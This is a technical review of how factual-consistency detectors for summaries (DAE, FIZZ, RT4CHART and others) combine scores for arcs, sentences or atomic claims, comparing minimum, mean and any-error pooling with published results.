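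Real judges share many of their mistakes, so their errors are not independent. Zhang and colleagues split summary sentences into atomic claims and had five open-weight language models judge each claim. They then reviewed 20 sentences that people had labelled as faithful but in which all five models had found an unsupported claim. They confirmed no error in 11 of the 20. False alarms are more common among such sentences than in general because people had already accepted them. Three of the five models also came from the same family. Even so, independent mistakes would seldom occur in all five models at once.

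*FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of an output like C. Its method splits a summary into atomic facts, scores each fact against the source and keeps the lowest score. In one summary that was consistent with its source, the fact "The tweet was about a rocket landing" scored only 0.33, which could be enough for the method to reject the summary. Given the whole sentence, the same NLI model correctly judged it to be supported.

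### Minimum and mean over summary sentences

Laban and colleagues compared three ways of combining sentence scores in SummaC-ZS, which gives each summary sentence the score of its best-matching source sentence. On their benchmark, balanced accuracy was 72.1% with the mean, 69.1% with the maximum and 68.8% with the minimum. Judging a summary by its best sentence thus worked about as well as judging it by its worst, even though the maximum ignores errors in all the other sentences. They point out that extreme scores can be noisy because NLI models are imperfect.

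The summaries usually had three sentences or fewer. If 5% of correct sentences were wrongly rejected (*a* = 5%), taking the minimum would reject only 14% of correct three-sentence summaries. The actual rate for whole sentences was probably much higher than 5%, partly because SummaC-ZS tends to give low scores to correct sentences that combine facts from several source sentences.

The average difference of 3.3 points may also understate the gap. Two of the six test sets consist of single sentences, for which the minimum and the mean are identical. If those two sets add nothing to the difference, it must average about five points on the other four.

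However, the size of the gap may depend on other details of the method. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) reimplemented SummaC-ZS with the mean. It scored 75.1% using the probability of entailment, and 69.0% when the probability of contradiction was first subtracted, as the published code does by default. This 6.1-point difference is almost twice the difference made by the pooling rule. Neither score matches the original 72.1%. Glover and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds, which Laban and colleagues confirmed they had tuned on the test set.

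Glover and colleagues also list results for SENTLI, a related method from Schuster and colleagues (2022). One version of it finds the source sentences that most strongly support or contradict a summary sentence, joins them together, and evaluates the summary sentence again against the joined text. On the same benchmark, this version scored 73.3% with the mean and 73.5% with the minimum. The extra context should reduce false alarms on sentences that combine several facts, which should help the minimum most. But the mean and minimum variants also differ by 2.8 points on FactCC's single sentences, where the pooling rule should make no difference, so something else must have varied too. The 0.2-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the minimum works better.

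Whether the judge gives graded scores or only a yes or no also matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds on DiverSumm, a collection of 563 summaries that average 8.5 sentences. For the graded scores, they used the probability that the judge assigned to answering "faithful". These are the ROC-AUC values:

| Judge | Minimum, yes or no | Mean, yes or no | Minimum, graded | Mean, graded |
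|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 76.4% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 76.2% | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2% | 67.9% | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 56.5% | 68.0% | 73.1% | 69.9% |

When the judges answer yes or no, the mean works better than the minimum for all five. When they give graded scores, the minimum works better for three and ties with the mean for one. A yes-or-no minimum has only two possible values, so one mistaken "no" gives a correct summary the same score as a summary full of errors. With graded scores, a correct summary whose weakest sentence scores 0.40 still ranks above an inconsistent one with a sentence that scores 0.01.

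The minimum does well here partly because the mean does poorly, since averaging dilutes errors more in long summaries. On HaluEval, a set of 20,000 summaries that average 3.6 sentences, the mean still beat the minimum by about two points for all five judges, even with graded scores.

DAE's arc scores are also graded, so the instability that Goyal and Durrett saw cannot be explained by yes-or-no answers. Graded scores help only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. In output C, the mistaken score of 0.03 is lower than the score of a real error.

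### Minimum and mean within a sentence

Evidence from units smaller than a sentence is more relevant to DAE. *WiCE* (2023), a later paper that Goyal and Durrett co-wrote, introduces a dataset of claims from Wikipedia and a method that splits each claim into subclaims. The paper describes the minimum as the more intuitive way to combine the subclaim scores, but also as "quite sensitive to mistakes" in the entailment model or the splitting. Its experiments instead used the harmonic mean, which lies between the minimum and the ordinary mean. Here too, the paper reports no figures for the minimum.

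These claims were short, and one sample of 50 contained only 127 subclaims, about 2.5 per claim. A minimum over so few subclaims can be unstable only if individual subclaims are misjudged fairly often. That seems plausible here, since the fine-tuned models judged about 85% of subclaims correctly. If 15% of supported subclaims were misjudged, 39% of correct claims with three subclaims would be misjudged too.

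With the minimum, one badly formed unit can also ruin a summary's score, even if the judge scores that unit correctly. Yang and colleagues used a language model to extract atomic facts, and it sometimes invented them. From a sentence about a mass that had risen above sea level, it produced "The mass is a noun". No news article supports that statement, so it gets a low score, and the minimum then gives the whole summary a low score for something it never said. Their method therefore discards any fact that the summary does not entail. Without this filter, balanced accuracy on a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries fell from 72.6% to 64.7%. On XSum summaries it rose from 69.3% to 70.0%, which is within the margin of error.

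The choice of model for extracting the facts mattered almost as much. Average accuracy over the two sets ranged from 65.2% to 71.0%, and models that wrote longer facts tended to do worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the NLI model has more trouble matching long facts with a source sentence, and that taking the minimum makes the problem worse. They did not test the mean with the same facts and judge, so their results show how fragile the minimum is but not that the mean would have been better.

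Zhang and colleagues compared the mean claim score with the minimum on two datasets in which people had labelled individual summary sentences. They used 4,903 sentences from TofuEval and 5,367 from MSumBench. A language model split the sentences into about five atomic claims each, and five other models judged the claims. They then correlated the pooled scores with the human labels. The mean had the higher correlation in all ten comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, for example, the correlation on TofuEval was 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum, and on MSumBench it was 0.28 for the mean and 0.20 for the minimum.

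A short sentence has about five scored arcs, so this result, with five units per sentence, is the nearest published parallel to DAE's choice. Misjudged claims can explain the result, since a single one can make the minimum wrong. Part of the difference may instead come from the human labels, if annotators tend to overlook a small error in a mostly correct sentence.

### When the most suspicious unit works better

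*FLARE* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a different field, program repair. In its system, a small diagnostic model gives every identifier, operator and keyword in a program a suspiciousness score. High scores indicate likely problems, so the counterpart of min pooling is to give each line the highest score of any unit in it. The system then takes the ten most suspicious lines and asks a language model for one revised program per line. It runs the revisions on a set of tests, keeps the best one, and repeats this for up to five rounds.

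Yao and colleagues compared this rule with averaging the scores in each line, using GPT-4o-mini to write the code:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved with the average | Solved with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 59.4% | 65.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 62.5% | 69.7% |

The differences are 10 problems on LiveCodeBench and 81 on BigCodeBench. Yao and colleagues attribute them to dilution, since a faulty unit can share its line with many harmless ones.

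Dilution affects DAE's mean in the same way, so the difference must lie in how much harm false alarms do. Training is one likely factor. The diagnostic model learned from 10,504 faulty programs, each with its first faulty unit marked, and its training rewarded it for scoring that unit above all the others in the program. Its training therefore directly targeted the highest score. DAE learned to label each arc separately. Its training penalised low scores for supported arcs, but it never compared the arcs in a sentence or gave extra weight to the lowest score.

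The system also compares lines only with other lines of the same program, so unlike a method that gives a verdict on a summary, it doesn't need a threshold that works across different lengths and styles.

False alarms also do little harm. In 100 failed programs that the researchers checked by hand, the line the model ranked most suspicious was the faulty one 67% of the time, and the faulty line was among the top ten 89% of the time. When the model flags a harmless line, the system wastes one attempt, and the tests show whether another attempt was better. DAE's minimum has no such check, so a single misjudged arc determines the verdict on the whole output. A person could provide that check by comparing each flagged phrase with the source, and the lowest-scoring arc is a sensible place to start.

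The most important difference is that the diagnostic model receives only programs that have already failed a test, so each one contains an error and the task is to find it. The false alarm formula describes how often min pooling rejects outputs with no errors, and the repair system never receives such a program.

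## Training an arc model on the rule that any error counts

A year after setting min pooling aside as unstable, Goyal and Durrett returned to the rule that any error counts. The 2021 version of DAE still judges each arc separately, but instead of averaging the scores, it labels each arc as supported or unsupported and treats a summary as inconsistent if any arc is unsupported. With only two labels, an arc is unsupported when its score is below 0.5, so this is min pooling with a fixed threshold of 0.5. False alarms can therefore still accumulate as the number of arcs grows.

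The study reports no results for the mean, so it doesn't show how much the new pooling rule matters. Several other things changed at the same time:

| | 2020 | 2021, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100,000 sentence pairs with automatic labels | 2,000 summaries in which people marked the errors |
| Input (source and output together) | Up to 128 tokens | Up to 512 tokens |
| Vectors for each arc | Head, child and grammatical label | Head and child |
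| Verdict on the whole output | Mean of the arc scores | Inconsistent if any arc is unsupported |

In a comparison that kept the any-arc rule fixed, Goyal and Durrett trained the 2021 model on automatically labelled paraphrases, much as they had in 2020. Its balanced accuracy on XSum summaries was 53.0%, compared with 78.7% after training on human labels. The rule evidently works only when the arc verdicts are accurate.

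### From marked words to arc labels

The human labels come from the XSum study by Maynez and colleagues, which covers 2,500 summaries. Goyal and Durrett kept 500 for testing and trained on the other 2,000.

An arc is labeled unsupported if annotators marked its head word or its child word, and supported otherwise. This avoids one of the 2020 objections to human arc labels, that annotators would need to understand grammatical labels.

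The arc labels now depend on how much text an annotator highlights. In "Engineers closed the old bridge on Tuesday", where the council closed the bridge, an annotator could reasonably mark the first word or the first two:

| Arc | True label | Label if "Engineers" is marked | Label if "Engineers closed" is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed → engineers (subject) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| closed → bridge (object) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
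| bridge → old (modifier) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| closed → Tuesday (time) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Marking the verb as well gives two supported arcs the wrong label. Some marks in this data are much broader. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reports that annotators often marked an entire summary if it did not capture the document's meaning well, even when it contained names that the document supports. Experts also disagree about what to mark. When Goyal and Durrett both looked for errors in another set of 50 summaries, they agreed on the erroneous passages 74% of the time.

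Overly broad marks affect only inconsistent summaries, because a summary with no marks has only supported arcs. They make the labels less useful for locating errors, but they may help the any-arc rule. If one error makes several arcs count as unsupported, the model can catch it by flagging any one of them.

### Learning from one label per summary

Marking words takes more work than giving a yes-or-no verdict on a summary. Goyal and Durrett therefore designed a second version, DAE-Weak, which judges arcs in the same way but learns only from summary labels. It relies on two constraints:

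- In a consistent summary, the source supports every arc.
- In an inconsistent summary, at least one arc is unsupported, and that arc does not also occur in the source.

The second constraint narrows the search for the error. Like the 2020 labels, it overlooks familiar arcs in the wrong context.

Let *F* be the set of arcs that must be supported. It contains every arc of a consistent summary, and those arcs of an inconsistent summary that also occur in the source. Let *C* contain the remaining arcs of an inconsistent summary, which are the candidates for the error. If *p<sub>a</sub>* is the probability that the source supports arc *a*, training maximises

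$$\mathcal{L} = \log \prod_{a \in F} p_a + \log\Bigl(1 - \prod_{a \in C} p_a\Bigr)$$

The first term rewards high scores for arcs that must be supported. The second applies only to inconsistent summaries. There are 2<sup>*m*</sup> ways to label *m* candidate arcs, and the constraint excludes only the one in which all are supported. The model treats the arcs as independent, so the probability of that labelling is the product of the candidates' scores. The other labellings have a total probability of 1 minus that product. The second term uses this total, so training doesn't require choosing one of them.

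Suppose the source is "The council closed the old bridge on Tuesday" and the summary is "Engineers shut the ageing bridge on Tuesday". None of the summary's four arcs occurs in the source, so all four are candidates, although only the arc from "shut" to "engineers" is wrong. If the model gives each arc a score of 0.9, the probability that all four are supported is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and the probability of at least one error is about 0.34. Because the summary is labelled "inconsistent", training lowers the arc scores to raise the probability of an error.

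To see which score it lowers most, let *z<sub>a</sub>* be the model's raw score for an arc, so that *p<sub>a</sub>* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z<sub>a</sub>*</sup>), and let *P* be the product of the candidates' probabilities. The gradient of the second term is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}\log(1-P) = -\frac{P}{1-P}\,(1-p_a)$$

The fraction *P*/(1 − *P*) is the same for every candidate, so the pressure on an arc is proportional to 1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*. It is strongest on the arc with the lowest score. When all four scores are 0.9, the pressure is equal, and nothing in this example shows which arc is wrong. But suppose the model is less sure that "ageing" matches "old":

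| Candidate arc | Supported? | Score | Downward pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut → engineers | No | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| shut → bridge | Yes | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| shut → Tuesday | Yes | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| bridge → ageing | Yes | 0.60 | 0.31 |

Training now pushes a correct arc's score down four times as hard as the wrong one's. If the score for "ageing" falls to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.90, the probability of at least one error rises to 96%. Training then pushes the other arcs' scores down only about a twentieth as hard as before, so it almost stops correcting the real error. If the arc to "engineers" had started with the lowest score, the same training would have identified the error without anyone marking it.

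Other summaries can correct such a mistake. If "ageing" replaces "old" in a consistent summary, the first term raises that arc's score again. However, Maynez and colleagues counted only about 23% of the annotated summaries as consistent, which would be fewer than 500 of the 2,000 used for training. Many correct rewordings probably never appeared in a consistent summary.

Arc labels avoid this guesswork. If an annotator marks only the "Engineers" arc, training pushes that arc's score down with a pressure of 0.90 and pushes the other three scores up.

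### When only a group has a label

Multiple-instance learning means learning about individual items from labels for whole groups. Each group is called a "bag" and its items are called "instances". The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance. If "positive" means "contains an error", this is the conjunctive rule. The second term of DAE-Weak's objective pools instances with "noisy-or", a common method that computes the probability of at least one positive instance assuming the instances are independent.

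Noisy-or is known to work poorly with large bags. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained speech recognisers on recordings labelled only with which speech sounds occurred, not when. On the test data, 40.7% of the recognised sounds were wrong with max pooling, which uses the highest instance score, compared with 91.5% with noisy-or. The noisy-or model could give a sound a 2% probability in each of 130 short frames and still assign a 93% probability to its occurring somewhere, so training did little to teach the model where the sound was.

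The same could happen with arcs. If an inconsistent summary has 30 candidate arcs that each score 0.9, the probability of at least one error is already 96%, but the any-arc rule would accept the summary because no score is below 0.5. DAE-Weak's bags are much smaller than 130 because XSum summaries are single sentences and arcs that also occur in the source are not candidates.

Max pooling can also fail. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train models to find mistakes in mathematical reasoning when only the correctness of the final answer is known. Each instance is the beginning of a solution, one step longer than the instance before it. With max pooling, the model soon gave meaningful scores only to the complete solution, which contains all the steps and is enough to predict the label. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that gives every instance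 some weight and suspicious instances more.

DAE-Weak could have a similar problem, because an arc's vectors depend on the whole source and summary. The encoder might detect an error in one place and lower the score of an arc elsewhere, and the summary label would not show this.

Training on the mean would bring back dilution. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, analyse detectors that learn to spot false answers from one label per answer. If only a few tokens carry evidence of an error, averaging weakens the training signal from them, more so in longer answers. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, compromise by training on the average of roughly the most suspicious tenth of the tokens.

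### How much the labels helped

Goyal and Durrett compared DAE and DAE-Weak with a sentence model that reads the same texts but gives only one verdict per summary. They also tried two kinds of artificial training data: sentences corrupted by rules like those for FactCC, and low-ranked machine paraphrases. These are the balanced accuracies on the 500 XSum test summaries:

| Training data | Sentence model | DAE-Weak | DAE |
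|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 examples with rule-based corruptions | 50.9% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| 40,000 examples with machine paraphrases | 54.2% | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| 2,000 summaries with human labels | 65.6% | 70.9% | 78.7% |

All the models trained on artificial errors performed close to chance on real ones, although they scored 94% to 98% on new artificial examples of the same kind. The artificial errors were too unlike real errors.

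DAE and DAE-Weak judge summaries by the same rule, so the 7.8-point gap between them measures what the arc labels add. DAE-Weak and the sentence model both learned from summary labels alone. The 5.3-point gap between them comes closest to showing that the conjunctive rule itself helps, but DAE-Weak also has separate arc representations and the hint that familiar arcs are supported. This gap is uncertain because the test set probably contained only about 120 consistent summaries.

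Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar benefit from detailed labels on the same XSum data. They trained one version of FactGraph to score links, using the marked words, and it rejected a summary if any link was unsupported. This version scored 81.1%, compared with 74.9% for the version that judged whole sentences.

The human labels transferred well between the four summarisers in the study. Leaving one system's summaries out of the training data changed DAE's accuracy on that system by less than three points. However, all four summarisers were trained on XSum, so they tended to make similar errors.

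The models did not transfer to CNN/DailyMail. The best of those trained on human XSum labels scored only 55.9% there, while DAE scored 76.7% after training on rule-based corruptions of CNN/DailyMail summaries. Human labels are evidently better only if they cover the kinds of error the model has to detect.

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) later tested the human-trained DAE on summaries from BART and similar systems, using separate thresholds for XSum and CNN/DailyMail. It scored 70.2% on XSum, significantly better than the eight other methods, and 65.4% on CNN/DailyMail, where it had no significant lead. They found that every method they examined needed a higher average threshold on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 may partly explain the earlier 55.9%.

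### Finding the wrong words

To test how well the models locate errors, Goyal and Durrett compared the arcs each model flagged as unsupported with the labels derived from human marks. Precision is the share of flagged arcs that are labeled unsupported, and recall is the share of arcs labeled unsupported that the model flags. F1 combines the two. They also converted the predictions for arcs into predictions for words, counting a word as unsupported if any of its arcs is.

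| Model | Judged by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | Arc | 69.7% | 78.2% | 73.7% |
| DAE-Weak | Arc | 54.9% | 76.6% | 63.9% |
| DAE | Word | 57.5% | 74.7% | 65.0% |
| DAE-Weak | Word | 56.2% | 62.3% | 59.1% |

DAE-Weak finds almost as many of the unsupported arcs as DAE, but 45% of the arcs it flags are labelled as supported, compared with 30% for DAE. This fits its training objective, which lowers the scores of all the new arcs in an inconsistent summary, including correct ones. The comparison also favours DAE, because it trained on labels made by the same conversion rule as the test labels and could learn patterns from that rule, such as treating every arc of a marked word as wrong.

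The word-level figures understate how well the models perform, because converting arcs back to words adds errors. If an annotator marks only "Engineers" in the bridge example, a perfect arc model flags just the arc from "closed" to "Engineers". Converting this arc to words flags both "closed" and "Engineers", so word-level precision is 50%.

### Training a summariser on the supported words

Since summarisers learn to add facts from references that do the same, Goyal and Durrett used DAE to find unsupported details in XSum's reference summaries and hide them from the summariser's training objective. The modified objective is

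$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} M_i \log p(w_i \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the article, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th word of the reference summary, and *M<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if DAE classifies the word as supported and 0 if not. Suppose the reference mentions a "90-year-old bridge" and the article gives no age. The summariser isn't trained to predict "90-year-old", but it still learns from most of the sentence, and the word remains part of the context for predicting later words.

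For this purpose they chose the version of DAE that did best on the test data, with a word-level recall of 83.9% and a precision of 62.0%. More than a third of the words it flagged were therefore supported, according to the human marks. These errors matter less here than when judging a summary, because wrongly hiding a word only wastes a little training data.

They trained BART on 50,000 examples in three ways: normally, with masking, and with loss truncation, an existing technique that filters out noisy examples. They then used DAE to check the summaries of about 11,000 test articles, and seven crowd workers judged each system's summaries of 50 articles. The human rating is the average percentage of workers who called a summary factual.

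| Training method | Words flagged by DAE | Summaries flagged by DAE | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| Masking with DAE | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

The human ratings are better evidence than DAE's scores, since DAE was also used to select which words to hide and the summariser may partly have learned to produce text that DAE scores well. The gain of 9.1 points is substantial, but its exact size is uncertain with only 50 articles. Workers were also told in the instructions that most claims would be at least mildly incorrect, which may have lowered all three ratings.

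Masking also discourages additions that are true. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in BART's summaries of XSum articles. They found 441 items that the article did not support but were true, and another 421 unsupported items that were false or that they could not confirm. DAE's masking treats both groups as errors, in line with the strict definition of consistency. Cao and colleagues instead trained a summariser with a penalty only for items their classifier judged false.

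Later methods do more than ignore unsupported words. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares ways to use marked errors as negative examples, including training that directly lowers the probability of the marked words. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) teaches a model to distinguish correct words from deliberately corrupted ones, such as "October" in place of "November". This returns to artificial errors, so the result needs testing on mistakes that summarisers really make. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model criticise each output several times and derives labels for individual tokens from the critiques, which removes the need for human annotators.

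## Atomic claims as the unit

Most recent methods use a language model to rewrite the output as atomic claims, short sentences that each state one fact, instead of taking units from the output's grammar. A judge then compares each claim with the source. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, established this approach.

A claim is an ordinary sentence, so any entailment model or language model can judge it without training on dependency arcs, and a reader can check it without knowing grammatical labels. Rewriting the text as claims can also replace "he" or "the company" with a name, so that each claim makes sense alone.

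### What a claim can hold

Suppose the source is "The council closed the old bridge on Tuesday after engineers found cracks in two piers, and it closed the tunnel on Friday." The output is "The council closed the old bridge on Friday after engineers found cracks in two piers." DAE would score nine arcs in this output, whereas a language model might write four claims:

| Claim | Arcs with the same content | True label of the claim |
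|---|---|---|
| The council closed the old bridge. | closed → council, closed → bridge, bridge → old | 1 |
| The old bridge closed on Friday. | closed → Friday | 0 |
| Engineers found cracks in two piers. | found → engineers, found → cracks, cracks → piers, piers → two | 1 |
| The bridge closed after engineers found the cracks. | closed → found | 1 |

The arc from "closed" to "Friday" also fits the tunnel's closing, but the second claim is false because it pairs the bridge with that day. A claim can also include "not", "may" or "all", which DAE's arcs often miss.

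However, a claim contains only what the language model writes into it. Without the fourth claim, nobody would check the order of events. The judge must also notice when a small word changes the meaning. RT4CHART, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed to keep such words in its claims, still sometimes treats a hedged statement in the source as equivalent to a definite one in the output.

### Three ways to pool claims

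Claim-based methods differ in how they turn verdicts on individual claims into a result for the whole output. The last column applies if the judge is right about all four claims above.

| Method | Verdict on each claim | Pooling | Result for the bridge output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Supported or not | Share of claims supported | 75% |
| Ragas faithfulness | Supported or not | Share of claims supported | 75% |
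| FIZZ | Score from 0 to 1 | Lowest score | Near 0 |
| RT4CHART | Entailed, contradicted or absent from the source | Any failed claim | Flagged |

FActScore compares the claims in a generated text with a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. Ragas is a toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues (2025), in *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*, describe its faithfulness score: it identifies the claims in an answer, checks whether each follows from the retrieved documents, and calculates

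$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{total number of claims}}$$

The supported fraction is mean pooling with unit scores of 0 or 1, so it dilutes errors in the same way as DAE's mean. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, used it to compare 28 language models on 1,800 conversations. GPT-5 scored 96.4%. The 50,400 summaries in the study contained about 1.1 million facts, or about 22 each, so a 3.6% error rate means an average of 0.8 unsupported facts per summary. If these facts were spread independently, about 55% of the summaries would contain at least one. The true share may well be lower, because errors tend to cluster and the judge flags some supported facts by mistake, but a score of 96% is still compatible with errors in a large share of the summaries.

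### FIZZ, step by step

FIZZ uses the same NLI model as SummaC but applies it to atomic facts instead of summary sentences. It works as follows:

1. A language model finds the words in the source and the summary that refer to the same person or thing, and rules replace pronouns with names. Where a description such as "the 27-year-old" stands for a footballer, FIZZ puts the player's name in front of it, so that the age remains available as a fact.
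2. Orca-2, a small language model, splits each summary sentence into facts. The prompt contains eight worked examples. A fact should be short and mention no more than two or three people or things.
3. The NLI model discards any fact that no summary sentence entails.
4. The NLI model compares each remaining fact with every source sentence, and the fact keeps its highest entailment score.
5. If the model still does not consider the fact entailed, FIZZ adds neighbouring sentences to the best match, up to three sentences in total, and keeps the highest score it finds.
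6. The lowest fact score becomes the score of the summary.

Yang and colleagues tested FIZZ on the same two sets of summaries by BART and similar systems as the human-trained DAE. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZZ | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.0% |
| FIZZ without neighbouring sentences | 72.2% | 66.3% | 69.3% |
| FIZZ without atomic facts | 63.6% | 65.8% | 64.7% |
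| DAE, trained on human labels | 65.4% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| FActScore | 60.8% | 68.0% | 64.4% |

FIZZ clearly outperforms DAE on CNN/DailyMail but does not outperform it on XSum, which DAE was trained on. The comparison with FActScore provides little evidence about pooling, because FActScore also used a different language model to split the summaries and another to judge the facts.

Replacing pronouns with names seems to matter as much as splitting text into atomic facts. When Yang and colleagues left the pronouns in both the source and the summary and did not add neighbouring sentences, FIZZ averaged 64.8%, about the same as without atomic facts. With names in both texts, it averaged 69.2%. In one example, a supported fact about Chris Gunter had an entailment score of 0.09 when the source sentence used "he" and 0.83 when it used his name.

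### RT4CHART, step by step

RT4CHART checks answers that a system has written from retrieved documents. In the main experiments GPT-4o mini did both the splitting and the judging.

1. The model rewrites each sentence of the answer as self-contained claims, keeping negations, quantities, times and words such as "may". It doesn't see the source at this stage, so the source cannot influence how it words the claims.
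2. RT4CHART divides the source into windows of 25 sentences, each sharing ten with the next. The model judges each claim against each window as entailed, contradicted or absent. One contradiction is enough for a provisional verdict of "contradicted". If there is none, one entailment is enough for "entailed".
3. The model judges the claim again with the whole source. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that window, but the model must find the evidence for its final verdict afresh.
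4. If any claim is contradicted or absent, RT4CHART flags the whole answer.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a policy on free trials. According to the source, the trial lasts 14 days, only new users are eligible, they must verify their identity, and they may ask for one extension of seven days. The answer makes five claims:

| Claim | Final verdict |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted |
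| Verification is not required | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Entailed |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by seven days | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | Absent |

The extension claim shows why the third step is needed. It depends on three separate source sentences, but each window in this small example holds only two, so the verdict for every window is "absent". The model accepts the claim only after reading the whole source. The supported fraction for this answer would be 40%.

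Yu and colleagues tested the system on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, a collection of answers with marked errors. On the 408 answers of RAGTruth++, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini with one prompt, no claims | 86.1% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| Vectara's detector | 100% | 26.9% | 42.4% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise their method's 35-point lead over Vectara, the best existing detector they tested. GPT-4o mini alone, reading the source and answer in one go, accounts for 30 of those points, and using claims and two rounds of checking adds about five. These additions helped far more with locating errors, where F1 rose from 8.1% to 40.4%.

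RT4CHART had an F1 of 84.5% on the larger RAGTruth-Enhance dataset, compared with 72.4% for Vectara. The dataset's labels may favour methods based on language models, because Yu and colleagues used a language model to choose which of the original labels to review.

Neither FIZZ nor RT4CHART was compared with a version that combines the same claim verdicts differently. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the mean over claims matched human labels better than the minimum in all ten comparisons.

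Some results show that the any-claim rule is sensitive to the choice of judge. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, recall on RAGTruth-Enhance rose from 92.0% to 99.2%, but precision fell from 78.1% to 66.3%, meaning that about a third of the flagged answers were consistent with their sources. On RAGTruth++, the same change raised F1 to 88.7%, so the better judge depends on the data.

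### Errors that splitting adds

A judge can be right about every claim and still give the wrong verdict on the output if the claims don't represent the output correctly.

A missing claim can hide an error completely, because pooling only combines the scores of claims that were judged. An invented claim usually lacks support in the source, so it lowers the score, especially when the pooling rule takes the minimum. A claim may also lose its context, for example by keeping a "she" that no longer refers to anyone, or differ slightly in meaning from the output.

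Recent checks suggest that extraction now rarely invents claims. Zhou and colleagues had three language models compare each extracted fact with its summary, and removed a fact if at least two of them found it unsupported. This removed 2,387 facts, or 0.22%. If each had come from a different summary, they would have affected 4.7% of the summaries, which would matter if each summary were scored by its lowest-scoring fact.

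People have checked smaller samples. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that only one of 410 claims misrepresented the original answer, while 13 made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, had problems in 11 of 120 passages:

| Problem | Passages |
|---|---|
| A slight change of meaning | 5 |
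| Incomplete splitting | 3 |
| An unresolved reference, such as a pronoun | 2 |
| Uninformative claims | 1 |

The researchers found no invented or missing claims. When they corrected the splits and ran the checker again, the scores of the faulty passages changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120 passages. But VetScore combines many claims into a weighted score, and a score based on the minimum could react much more strongly to the same faults.

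Overlap between claims is harder to call a mistake, because each claim may be accurate. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, had three annotators examine how four methods split the sentences of 25 answers. FActScore's prompt covered the content well, but its claims nearly always overlapped, so it scored close to zero for uniqueness. It also produced trivial claims, such as that a date is a date. If the output gets a day wrong and three claims repeat that day, the supported fraction counts one error three times.

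### How the number of claims changes the score

Nothing in an output fixes how many claims it contains. The bridge output, for example, has one error, the day. Here are four ways to split it, all of them accurate:

| Split | Claims | Supported fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | The council closed the old bridge on Friday ✗; engineers found cracks in two piers ✓ | 1 of 2 = 50% |
| Medium | The council closed the old bridge ✓; the old bridge closed on Friday ✗; engineers found cracks in two piers ✓; the bridge closed after engineers found the cracks ✓ | 3 of 4 = 75% |
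| Fine | The medium claims, plus: the bridge is old ✓; the bridge has piers ✓; engineers found cracks ✓; there were cracks in the piers ✓ | 7 of 8 = 87.5% |
| Overlapping | The council closed the old bridge on Friday ✗; the old bridge closed on Friday ✗; the bridge's closure on Friday followed the discovery of cracks ✗; engineers found cracks in two piers ✓ | 1 of 4 = 25% |

The output and its error are the same in every row, but the score ranges from 25% to 87.5%. Finer splitting raises the supported fraction when it adds proportionally more correct claims than wrong ones, and lowers it when it spreads the error across several claims.

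With a perfect judge, the minimum and the any-claim rule would give the same verdict for all four splits. But when the judge makes mistakes, the verdict also depends on the number of claims, because each additional claim is another chance for a false alarm.

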